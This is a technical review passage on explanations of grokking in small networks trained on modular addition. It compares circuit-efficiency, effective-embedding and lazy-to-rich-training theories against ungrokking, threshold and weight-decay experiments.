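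Varma and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network was very close to Nanda and colleagues', with the same learning rate and usual weight decay. The first prediction was about efficiency. To get networks that only memorise, they trained on random labels, which leave nothing general to learn. For networks that only generalise, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the cosine waves of the addition algorithm made up more than 95 per cent of the size of the logits. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random seed, and recorded the norm and the logit for the correct answer.

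For logits of a given size, memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while generalising networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. This directly supports the central assumption. But results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones. The comparison also assumes that a network memorises real sums in the same way as random labels, although it could store a sum and its mirror image (a + b and b + a) as one fact. This would save little when the training set holds 12 per cent of the table, since few pairs would have their mirror image in the set too.

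The most striking prediction is ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if training continues on fewer than D_crit examples, because memorising is then more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the complete table, then removed most of the pairs and kept training. When few enough pairs remained, accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed, although the networks had previously learnt them. Neural networks often forget old material when they train on new material, but these networks were training only on pairs they had already seen.

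Varma and colleagues also derive two separate predictions about the details of ungrokking from the theory. Final accuracy should drop sharply around a particular dataset size, and that size should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Both predictions held for modular addition, where the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. On nine other tasks with modular arithmetic and permutations, accuracy often fell to nearly zero, and for most tasks the threshold was again the same at every weight decay. This is hard to explain if weight decay merely helps training, since stronger weight decay did not help preserve the general solution.

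The fourth prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise to partial test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended with partial test accuracy, including one at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully.

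Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, their theory doesn't strictly imply it. The theory allows κ to be 2 or more, in which case one circuit would take all the weight and networks near the threshold would grok either fully or not at all. Varma and colleagues also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, their partial accuracy was a long intermediate stage rather than a final balance between two circuits.

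### Which circuit wins and how long it takes

A network's final accuracy on a given dataset can depend on its starting weights, which would not happen if efficiency alone determined the final state. One network trained from random weights reached about 70 per cent test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already generalised fell to about 70 per cent only when 800 to 1,000 examples remained. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

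In a related check on small datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution always ended with lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. So training from scratch had failed to reach a solution with lower training loss. For datasets in this range, knowing which solution is best isn't enough to predict when, or whether, a new network will find it.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of dependence on the starting point. It proposes that a network that starts in a low-accuracy state stays there until random variation between training batches pushes it over a barrier in the loss, and that the delay is the time this takes. This fits the gap between the two thresholds, but Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their runs had no variation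 between batches and something else must have moved their networks.

The length of the delay also varies far more than one would expect from the efficiency argument alone. In one run by Varma and colleagues with 1,532 examples, 12 per cent of the table, test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million steps. It stayed there for another 10 million steps, then rose to 100 per cent as the norm suddenly dropped. Nanda and colleagues' main network, with 2.5 times as many examples and similar settings, needed about 10,000 steps. Varma and colleagues chose their run as an illustration, but that choice cannot explain a 1,800-fold difference. They suggest that the network learned a more efficient generalising circuit late in training, which would be slower to learn than the one it had been using, but they did not independently measure how fast either circuit is learned.

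*Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023) leaves open why grokking time rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. One possible explanation is that near D_crit the two circuits are almost equally efficient, so there is little to gain from switching and the network changes very slowly. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) proves a similar result for a simple classification problem, where training close to a critical point can follow the overfitted solution for arbitrarily long before it turns to the general one. The paper conjectures that other cases of grokking work the same way, but nobody has shown this for the modular-addition transformer.

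A formula fitted to many runs can describe the dependence on data without explaining it. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings. Across the 297 runs that grokked, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to

(share of data)^−2.04 × (weight decay)^−0.64 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (width)^−0.27.

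Doubling the data therefore makes generalisation about four times as fast. But the formula fails badly when extended to small datasets. Cutting the data by a factor of 2.5 should lengthen training about 6.5 times, far less than 1,800 times. Going from 30 to 29 per cent of the table should add 7 per cent to training time, whereas Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40 to 50 per cent for each percentage point of data removed on permutations. Kataria used no training set smaller than 30 per cent of the table, and the fit leaves out runs that had not generalised by step 150,000, so it probably misses the steepest part of the curve.

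*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also derives a delay, with upper and lower bounds, from the norm gap between the two solutions. A rough calculation shows that the gap can't fully explain the delay. Kataria found that by the time a network generalised, its norm had typically fallen to 42 per cent of its value at memorisation. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, weight decay shrank every weight by a tenth of a per cent per step. If nothing opposed it, that fall would take about 870 steps, but their main network took roughly ten times as long. For most of the delay, then, either the gradient was opposing the shrinkage or the network was still building the circuit that would make a smaller norm possible.

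Varma and colleagues tracked the two circuits through one randomly chosen grokking run. They treated the part of the output made up of the addition algorithm's cosines as the generalising circuit, and everything else as the memorising circuit. They included all 56 frequencies so that they didn't need to know the key ones. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm was at its peak. By step 1,500, the generalising circuit was contributing more to the correct logit than the memorising circuit. Test loss started to fall only at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

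Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits' contributions to the logits grew while the weight norm fell. The network was getting larger logits out of less weight, possibly by shedding parameters that did nothing useful. The simple picture of norm moving from one circuit to the other therefore fits only the later part of the run. The exact point where the two contributions cross isn't reliable, because the method tends to overstate the generalising circuit and understate the memorising one.

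### Where the slow learning comes from

The circuit-efficiency theory assumes that the generalising circuit is learned slowly. The evidence for this assumption comes from Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, which show the circuit growing long after the network fits its training data. Varma and colleagues list the reason for this slow learning as an open question. Their theory therefore can't explain what the progress measures record during the plateau, because it takes those measurements as a premise.

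*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) had already proposed a theory with a similar structure. The theory treats a network as a set of patterns. The share of training examples that each pattern classifies correctly grows along an S-shaped curve with its own speed, midpoint and ceiling. In this model, grokking occurs when fast patterns that generalise badly come first, but training ultimately favours a slower pattern that generalises well. With different ceilings, the same model reproduces double descent, in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again.

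Davies and colleagues also used their theory to predict that grokking should appear as network size increases, if a larger network is like one that has trained for longer. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 and found that test loss first fell with width, rose steeply around the size at which networks could fit the training set, and then fell again.

Davies and colleagues mark one pattern as preferred without explaining why training favours it. Varma and colleagues explain the preference by efficiency, which they can measure and which implies a threshold that the pattern model cannot predict. But in both theories the researchers choose the numbers that determine learning speed, which are the midpoints of the curves in the pattern model and the starting subweights in the efficiency model.

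Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, partly measured speed instead of assuming it. They timed how long transformers of many sizes took to fit random labels and how long they took to generalise on modular division. Small networks generalised sooner than they could have memorised, and showed no delay even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. As networks grew, memorising sped up more than generalising did, and beyond a certain size memorising came first.

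Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times crossed correlated closely with the size at which every run began to show a delay (rank correlation 0.99), although the delay began in networks about a third smaller than the crossing predicted. Song and Ye also extended their fitted curves to larger primes and predicted that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. They found five exceptions at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

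This is good evidence that grokking depends on how fast the network memorises relative to how fast it generalises, and not only on which solution needs less norm. It bears more on why memorisation comes first than on how long the delay lasts. Song and Ye's generalisation time is the time at which the network reaches 99 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs, so in a run that groks it already includes the delay. Their simplified models of why this time varies with network size and modulus do not reproduce the variation they observed.

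### Later tests of the threshold

Several groups have since looked for a critical dataset size by training new networks on different amounts of data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, 2024) trained 11 networks for each combination of dataset size and width on addition modulo 113. Networks of width 64 reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while networks of width 32 needed 4,000. They also report semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples below those sizes. Their main plot shows averages over seeds, so partial accuracy there could reflect a mix of runs that generalised fully and runs that did not generalise at all. However, they also show an individual run that levelled off at partial accuracy.

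Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that memorise from the start and never generalise. Their result therefore does not replicate the stronger prediction of Varma and colleagues, whose networks had learned to generalise and then lost that ability.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also reports that a network trained on modular addition generalises only above a certain number of examples. As the training set grew past that point, the time to generalise fell from 3,500 steps to 500, while the time to memorise the training set hardly changed. The two times were then about equal, so the delay disappeared.

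In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of whether the threshold is sharp. They used a physics method to distinguish a true phase transition from a gradual change. In a phase transition, the change should become sharper as the system grows, and curves for systems of different sizes should cross at one point. They treated the modulus as the system's size and measured how strongly a network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, with 50 seeds for each condition. The curves sharpened as the modulus grew and crossed when the training set held about 39 per cent of the table, or 42 per cent in a finer sweep with larger moduli.

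Varma and colleagues would expect a sharp threshold, but not a constant percentage. Forty per cent of the table is about 5,100 pairs for modulus 113 and 63,000 for modulus 397. For D_crit to rise that much, the parameter norm needed for the general algorithm would have to grow as much as the norm needed to memorise twelve times as many pairs, and nothing in the theory suggests that it does. The evidence on whether the percentage is constant also conflicts. Nanda and colleagues' networks did much better with modulus 401 than with modulus 53 when trained on the same share of the table. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, reports that the share needed for grokking depends mainly on the modulus. Three tidy findings from that study's single-seed runs disappeared when the researchers added more seeds, which is a reason for caution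 about small experiments.

Training time affects all of these thresholds. Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues' networks had not generalised by that point on 20 per cent of the table, about 2,550 pairs, yet many of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised with 2,050 or fewer after millions of steps. A threshold measured at a fixed stopping time is the smallest dataset on which a network generalises before training stops. It exceeds D_crit by an amount that depends on the delay we are trying to explain.

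The same problem affects the claim that weight decay makes no difference to the threshold. In Kataria's sweep, nearly all networks grokked at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60 per cent did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical strength the memorised solution is stable, so more training wouldn't help. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also estimates a critical weight decay, from 210 small runs, but calls its test of how grokking scales near that point underpowered. These results would contradict Varma and colleagues if the networks that failed would never have generalised. But by Kataria's own formula, a tenfold reduction in weight decay makes grokking take 4.4 times as long, so a network that needs more than about 34,000 steps to grok at a weight decay of 1 would not grok at 0.1 before the cut-off of 150,000 steps.

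Ungrokking largely avoids this problem because the network starts with the general solution, so there is no delay if it keeps that solution. It would be the best experiment to repeat with other widths, moduli and optimisers. The sweeps by Huang, Bi and Kataria all started from untrained networks, so they don't test whether a network loses the general solution below the threshold.

Other experiments show that the threshold depends on the training method. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained a second network for modulus 107 to match the first network's output probabilities. With 20 per cent of the table, the second network generalised quickly, while a network trained on the correct answers alone had not generalised after 30,000 steps. The probabilities contain more information than the answers,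 so this does not refute a threshold for ordinary training, but it does show that a network can learn the general solution on a dataset where ordinary training fails to find it. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026), an independent researcher, changed only the order of the examples. On 0.3 per cent of the table for modulus 9,973, networks reached 99.5 per cent test accuracy with two fixed orders, but only 0.3 per cent accuracy when the order was reshuffled throughout training.

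### The reply on grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, because networks sometimes grok without any. They speculate that another effect also favours the generalising circuit, such as a tendency of gradient descent towards certain solutions, and that the speed of the switch to that circuit depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Grokking would then slow down as weight decay gets weaker, but would still happen with none. They conclude that efficiency is "at least one part of the true explanation when weight decay is present".

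This is a reasonable extension, but they did not measure the other effect, and they introduced it to explain results that were already known. The extension could be tested by taking networks that have generalised and training them further on small datasets without weight decay. If the other effect favours the same circuits as weight decay, these networks should still ungrok, but more slowly.

Singh and colleagues reject the link with weight norm altogether, because their networks generalised without weight decay while the norm was rising. A rising norm doesn't refute circuit efficiency, which concerns the norm needed for logits of a given size. If the logits grew too, the network could have become more efficient while its total norm increased. Those networks also learnt from the outputs of a network that had already grokked. When Singh and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on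 30 per cent of the table, those with weight decay grokked, while those without it had not grokked by step 15,000.

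## A solvable model of embeddings: the time needed to learn a structured representation

The circuit-efficiency theory assumes that the general solution is slow to learn. In an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate how slow. They explained the time to generalise in terms of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. They built what physicists call an effective theory, a simplified model that reproduces a system's overall behaviour without following all its parts, just as one can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without tracking each molecule. Their model describes training by the positions of the embeddings and leaves out the rest of the network.

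### How training sums shape the embeddings

The toy task is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, with no wrapping around. Each number a has a vector Eₐ. The network adds the vectors of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer. Since 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 give the same vector sum, they count as one example, so there are 55 examples.

Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4 and 1 + 3. The decoder has to answer 4 for both totals. If it never gives the same output for two different totals, the totals must be equal:

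E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃, or equivalently E₃ − E₀ = E₄ − E₁.

The four vectors are then the corners of a parallelogram. If the training set also contains 1 + 5 and 2 + 4, the same argument gives E₄ − E₁ = E₅ − E₂. Combining the two results gives E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃, so a network that has learnt the answer to 0 + 5 will also get 2 + 3 right without having seen it. If the only numbers are 0 to 5, three more sums (0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3) force all six vectors into an evenly spaced line. Seven of the 21 possible sums are therefore enough to fix the arrangement. Liu and colleagues count eight, but their list includes 2 + 4 twice.

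Liu and colleagues' representation quality index is the share of possible parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance. It is 1 when the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line and almost always 0 when they are random vectors. They also used the parallelograms in trained networks to predict which unseen sums each network would get right. For ten numbers with one-dimensional embeddings, the predicted accuracy agreed well with the measured accuracy.

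### The data threshold and the slowest mode

To describe how the embeddings move, Liu and colleagues replace the real training loss with an effective loss:

effective loss = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² ÷ sum of |Eₖ|².

The average is over all pairs of training examples with the same answer, i + j = m + n. It is zero when the four embeddings in every such pair form a parallelogram. Dividing by the total size of the embeddings removes the trivial solution of shrinking them all to zero. The decoder doesn't appear in the formula.

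Ten numbers on a line have ten positions, but shifting or stretching the whole line keeps every parallelogram intact, so the training set has to supply eight independent equations to fix the rest. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set doing this rises sharply at around 40 per cent of the examples, or 22 of the 55. In real training runs, the number of steps needed to bring the index above 0.95 also changed abruptly at around 40 per cent. For permutations of three objects, they observed a threshold at about 50 per cent of the 36 pairs. The measured accuracy in that task was higher than the parallelograms implied, so those networks also generalised in some way that the index does not measure.

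The theory also gives a learning time. Any departure from the final arrangement is a sum of modes, patterns of displacement that each shrink exponentially at their own rate λ. Two modes, the shift and the stretch, have a rate of zero and do no harm. The slowest of the others, with rate λ₃, determines how long the line takes to form:

number of steps ≈ 1/(λ₃ × learning rate of the embeddings).

After this many steps, the slowest mode has shrunk to 37 per cent of its original size. In the example that Liu and colleagues plot, the line took about three times as long to form, by which point 5 per cent of the mode would remain.

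As the training set shrinks towards the threshold, λ₃ falls to zero and the learning time grows without limit. This offers a possible reason for the steep dependence on data that Power and colleagues measured, which the circuit-efficiency theory does not explain. One can also calculate λ₃ from the list of training examples before the run starts, whereas restricted loss requires the finished network. But the theory agrees with real runs only qualitatively. The formula in the text differs by a factor of two from the line that Liu and colleagues draw through their results, so it does not reliably predict the number of steps.

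### Four outcomes and how to remove the delay

The delay also depends on how soon the network fits its training set. The effective loss leaves out the decoder, so it cannot be used to calculate that time. Liu and colleagues studied it experimentally, giving the embeddings and the decoder separate learning rates, varying these and the decoder's weight decay, and sorting the runs into four outcomes. "Fits" and "generalises" here mean reaching 90 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps.

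| Outcome | Fits training set | Generalises | Steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | fewer than 1,000 |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorisation. A very slow decoder with fast embeddings generalised, but only after a long time. Comprehension required embeddings that learnt somewhat faster than the decoder. In the sweeps over the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, grokking appeared at settings between those that produced comprehension and those that produced memorisation, and Liu and colleagues regard it as a sign of badly chosen settings. All these addition runs trained on 45 of the 55 examples, well above the threshold, so a shortage of data can't explain why some of them grokked.

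In the toy model, larger batches and smaller initial embeddings both reduced the delay, while weight decay on the embeddings made little difference. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, weight decay on the decoder alone made generalisation come much earlier. With enough dropout, the network generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay vanished. Liu and colleagues also produced a delay on images of handwritten digits by training on only 1,000 images and starting from unusually large weights.

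These experiments show that the delay depends on the balance between the embeddings and the decoder. They don't isolate the arrangement of the embeddings as the cause, because dropout and decoder weight decay also make memorising harder.

A deeper problem with combining the theory and the experiments is that Liu and colleagues derive the effective loss for a linear decoder that hardly changes while the embeddings move, but grokking needs a decoder that learns fast enough to fit the training set first. A decoder that has memorised the training set can also give the same answer for two different sums of embeddings, and then nothing forces the embeddings to form a parallelogram. A follow-up, *GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), models the embeddings as interacting particles and explains the boundary between generalisation and overfitting as the learning rates of the embeddings and decoder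 vary. Explaining which networks generalise does not explain how long generalisation takes.

### The index and the Fourier measures on the same run

The index would disagree completely with restricted loss on a modular-addition run, even though the effective theory, in which embeddings approach their final arrangement smoothly, might suggest that it would serve as a similar progress measure. The finished network places its numbers on circles. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 have the same answer, and the midpoints of both pairs lie in the direction of two o'clock. But the midpoint of 1 and 3 is 87 per cent of the way from the centre to the rim, while the midpoint of 0 and 4 is halfway out. Because the midpoints differ, the four numbers don't form a parallelogram.

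The same is true of any two different pairs with the same answer when the modulus is an odd prime. The index would therefore stay near zero even as restricted loss fell and test accuracy reached 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest measuring distance by how the decoder reads the totals. They also note that the index can be near zero in a network that generalises using one well-ordered dimension and ignores the others. Conversely, key frequencies have no obvious counterpart in the toy task, where the numbers lie on a line.

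For their transformer, Liu and colleagues looked instead at the directions in which the embeddings varied most. After 1,000 steps, training accuracy was 100 per cent, validation accuracy was 10 per cent and the embeddings had no visible structure. After 20,000 steps, the network generalised perfectly and the embeddings formed a circle. This shows that the circle and generalisation appear together, but not that the circle comes first. They also recomputed the network's accuracy during training with the embeddings restricted to the main directions of the final embeddings. This measure resembles restricted loss and, like it, can be computed only once the final network is known.

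Even an index adapted to circles would describe only the embeddings, whereas restricted loss depends on the whole path from input to output. If the circle were complete thousands of steps before test accuracy rose, slow embeddings could not account for the rest of the delay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found a gap of this kind when they fitted a fresh output layer to the neurons' activity. They also proved that, for specially constructed starting weights, the fresh layer is accurate from the first step of the period they analyse, while the network's own output layer becomes accurate only at the end. So a good internal representation isn't always sufficient for generalisation, though it may be necessary.

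### The objection from semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues object that the theory covers a non-modular task and an architecture with little expressive power, and that it doesn't explain semi-grokking. The toy network has addition built in, so it only has to arrange its vectors, while a transformer must also learn how to combine them. The theory allows partial accuracy when the data determine only part of the arrangement. But Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking runs had at least 1,500 training pairs for 113 numbers. If pairs with the same answer supplied equations as they do in the toy task, they would supply well over a thousand, far more than enough to determine every position.

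Ungrokking is even harder for the theory to explain. Once the embeddings form a regular line, the effective loss is zero for every possible training set. Removing examples would therefore not move the embeddings, and the network should keep its general solution, but Varma and colleagues' networks lost theirs. The effective loss includes neither a memorised solution nor a penalty for large weights, so nothing in it favours a return to memorisation.

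### Do newer theories of feature emergence predict the delay?

Theories from 2025 and 2026 directly analyse modular addition and derive features that Liu and colleagues could only observe. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses a network with one hidden layer. At first the output layer fits the training set using random hidden features, and the signal that reaches the hidden layer is mostly noise. Once the output layer has fitted the data, the signal carries information about the right answers, and its strength is proportional to weight decay when weight decay is small. Each hidden neuron then climbs towards a peak of an "energy" function, and for modular addition with an odd modulus every peak is a wave of a single frequency.

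This addresses why memorisation comes first, since the hidden layer needs a fitted output layer to receive a useful signal. Tian also shows that a useful signal can arrive at the start if the output layer begins with small weights, and starting those weights at zero sped up feature learning. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40 per cent of the table grokked with a small weight decay but not without weight decay.

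Tian's main quantitative prediction is that, for modulus M, a number of examples proportional to M log M is enough to keep the useful peaks in place. The required share of the table should therefore fall as M grows, by nearly two-thirds between moduli 113 and 397. Tian's experiments follow this pattern, but Bi and colleagues found a threshold near 40 per cent that did not change with the modulus. The theory also implies that weaker weight decay gives a weaker signal and so slower learning, but it does not predict how long learning takes.

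Other work explains the features better than the timing. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, predict that the number of frequencies a deep network uses grows with the logarithm of the modulus, but this describes the finished solution. The derivation by He and colleagues also concerns features, but they report a grokking run in which the weight norm was still growing when test loss dropped sharply. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which a falling total norm triggers generalization.

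Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, comes closer to deriving the delay. Musat proves that, for vanishingly small learning rates and weight decay, training after memorisation amounts to reducing the weight norm while keeping the training loss at zero. Musat then uses this result to derive an approximate formula for how the first layer of a two-layer network changes. Simulations that use the formula reproduce both the delay and the learning of structured features.

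The most explicit prediction of timing is by Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. In their theory, weight decay prevents the network from matching its training targets exactly, even when every answer is correct. The remaining error is proportionally largest where the current features represent the task poorly. It strengthens the features the task needs, while weight decay shrinks them, and the network generalises once they are strong enough. When weight decay is weak, this gives

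steps to generalise ∝ 1/(learning rate × weight decay).

Pracher and colleagues tested this on 7,560 small networks and 1,890 transformers trained on addition modulo 23. In the small networks that grokked, the time at which test accuracy began to rise followed the formula. The transformers showed the same scaling when the time was measured at a higher accuracy threshold. The formula predicts how the times of different runs compare, but predicting the number of steps also requires constants that Pracher and colleagues fitted to the outcomes. The formula also does not hold everywhere. It implies that halving weight decay doubles the time, whereas Kataria's fitted formula implies an increase of only 56 per cent.

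*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports an even closer fit, explaining over 97 per cent of the variation in delay on modular addition and multiplication. It also predicts no grokking on sparse parity, because the final norm there exceeded the norm at memorisation in all 15 runs. But Barak and colleagues observed grokking on sparse parity, as did Merrill and colleagues, so the prediction can hold only in some settings.

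A formula for the delay can be correct without identifying its cause. Pracher and colleagues point out that the delay can depend on learning rate and weight decay in the same way in linear models with fixed features, which learn no new representation. They also list Gaussian processes, statistical models without learned embeddings, among the systems that grok. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) had argued that no theory at the time could explain grokking in such models. Slow learning of embeddings is therefore only one possible cause of a delay, and the timing of a run can't show whether it was the cause in that run.

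## Models and experiments on slow feature learning: the lazy-to-rich transition

Liu and colleagues' theory describes how embeddings become ordered but leaves out the decoder, so it can't explain why a network fits its training set before they do. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network can fit its training examples with whatever features it starts with, and may change those features to suit the task only later. They call the early stage lazy training and the later stage rich training. In this account, the delay is the time the network spends relying on unsuitable features before it learns better ones.

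### Fitting the training set with the starting features

A feature is a quantity that a network computes from its input and uses in its answer. In lazy training the weights move so little that the features hardly change, and a simple formula approximates the network's output:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here f(w, x) is the output for input x with weights w, and w₀ are the starting weights. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each weight. Because the gradient stays fixed at its starting value, training amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the gradient's entries. This model can still fit complicated patterns, since the gradient may depend on x in a complicated way.

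Multiplying the gradients for two inputs together gives the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises the output for x′. The kernel therefore measures how similar two inputs are, and during lazy training it determines how the network generalises.

Modular addition shows why this can fail. Suppose a wide two-layer network starts from random weights and receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Under its starting kernel, two sums are similar mainly when they share a number in the same position. The training examples most similar to 100 + 20 are then sums such as 100 + 21 and 99 + 20, none of which has the same answer. The network can fit its training examples with this kernel, but the fit doesn't help it predict the sums left out of training.

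Widening a network, enlarging its starting weights or shrinking its labels all make training lazier. Kumar and colleagues mostly multiply the network's output by a constant, α, instead. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a great deal, so the network can fit its data before its features have changed much.

### A regression task with an adjustable delay

To study the transition mathematically, Kumar and colleagues chose a task in which the input x is a list of D random numbers and the correct answer is ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction. Their network has N neurons and computes

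f(x) = (α/N) × sum of [hᵢ + (ε/2)hᵢ²], where hᵢ = wᵢ · x.

They trained only the weights wᵢ, with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Each neuron has a linear part, which is useless for this task, and a quadratic part, which the task needs. The constant ε sets the strength of the quadratic part. When ε is small, the starting kernel strongly favours linear functions and is poorly suited to the task.

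For other tasks, they measure this fit by kernel alignment, yᵀKy/(‖K‖ ‖y‖²), where y is the list of test labels and K is the kernel's table of similarities between the test inputs. Alignment is high when inputs with similar labels are also similar under the kernel.

If the kernel stays fixed from the start, learning a quadratic function takes a number of examples proportional to D². A network that learns features needs a number proportional to D. When the number of examples falls between these two amounts, the network can generalise only by changing its features, and a lazy network changes them late. In the experiments, networks failed to generalise from 50 examples and grokked with 120. With 500, the training and test losses fell together.

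Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features than the ones it started with. These delays are the time between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, since a regression task has no natural measure of accuracy. In another regression task, where the two losses fell together throughout, Kumar and colleagues made a single run appear to grok just by changing how close an answer had to be to count as correct.

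The polynomial model is simple enough to split the test loss exactly into three parts:

test loss = ¼(|β|²/D − αε Tr(M)/D)² + |αεM − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D

The vector w̄ is the average of the neurons' weight vectors, and the matrix M records the directions in which they point. The first term is large when the quadratic part of the output has the wrong overall size, and the second is large when the weights are poorly aligned with β. The last term measures the leftover linear part of the output. In a grokking run, this term and the test loss rise first, because the network is fitting its data with the functions that are easiest to fit with its initial kernel. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the training data, the weights begin to align with β, the linear part shrinks and the test loss falls.

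Restricted and excluded loss separate the general solution from the rest of the output in a similar way, but they require the finished network, while this formula requires only the true answer, β. The formula shows which part of the error is responsible for the test loss at a given moment, but it doesn't forecast the fall in test loss, since its terms always add up to the current value.

Kumar and colleagues tested the causal role of alignment by changing it directly. They kept the inputs and architecture fixed and replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the starting kernel, ordered from easiest to hardest for the kernel to fit. The network generalised at once with the easiest eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalised with the 100th. Separately, on the polynomial task, they added a small amount of the final solution to the starting weights, and the early rise in test loss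 disappeared. So alignment affects the delay in this model. But harder labels also take longer to fit, so changing them affects more than the time needed to learn features.

### A delay with a rising weight norm

Kumar and colleagues also present a case of grokking that they say theories based on weight norm can't explain. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on 90 per cent of the addition table modulo 23, using squared error, plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 100 and no weight decay. The network reached perfect training accuracy after about 2,000 passes through the data and generalised at around 3,000 to 4,000. Its weight norm rose during training.

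The delay is short, and the test set has only about 53 pairs. A network that had learned only that a + b equals b + a could get roughly 86 per cent of them right, because most of them appear in the training set in reverse order. Even so, the run shows that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm.

This result is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency because, as with Singh and colleagues' networks, the outputs may have grown along with the norm. When the network first got every training example right, its training loss was still about 0.06, and it later fell to zero, so the outputs were still moving towards their targets while the norm rose. To show that the general solution was less efficient, Kumar and colleagues would have needed to train another network to memorise equally many pairs to the same loss, and compare the norms. Varma and colleagues had also limited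 their explanation to training with weight decay.

### What the output-scale sweep shows

The α sweep most relevant to restricted and excluded loss uses Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer, trained on modular addition with AdamW. Kumar and colleagues report that changing only α lengthened the delay or eliminated it. At α = 0.15, the test curve was nearly indistinguishable from the training curves.

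In a related experiment, they varied both α and weight decay. With α at 0.5 and weight decay at 1, the delay was long. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. They suggest that a large α keeps the network in lazy training, while weight decay pushes it out.

The lazy-to-rich account is compatible with circuit efficiency, which does not explain why the generalising circuit is slow to learn. If a small α speeds up that circuit, the delay should vanish under both accounts. α also has no obvious effect on which circuit is more efficient, because it multiplies the outputs of both. One could test this by measuring the critical dataset size at several values of α, which Kumar and colleagues did not do. Circuit efficiency implies that this size should stay the same while the delay changes.

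Changing α may also affect more than laziness. Kumar and colleagues recommend dividing the learning rate by α² so that the output changes at the same initial speed in every run. This makes sense for plain gradient descent, but AdamW already adjusts its steps for the size of the gradients, so the division changes how far the weights move. If they applied it to the transformer, the run at α = 0.15 had a learning rate 44 times as high as the run at α = 1. AdamW normally multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so weight decay would also have shrunk the weights 44 times as fast. At Nanda and colleagues' settings, a weight that did nothing useful would then lose half its size in about 15 steps instead of 700.

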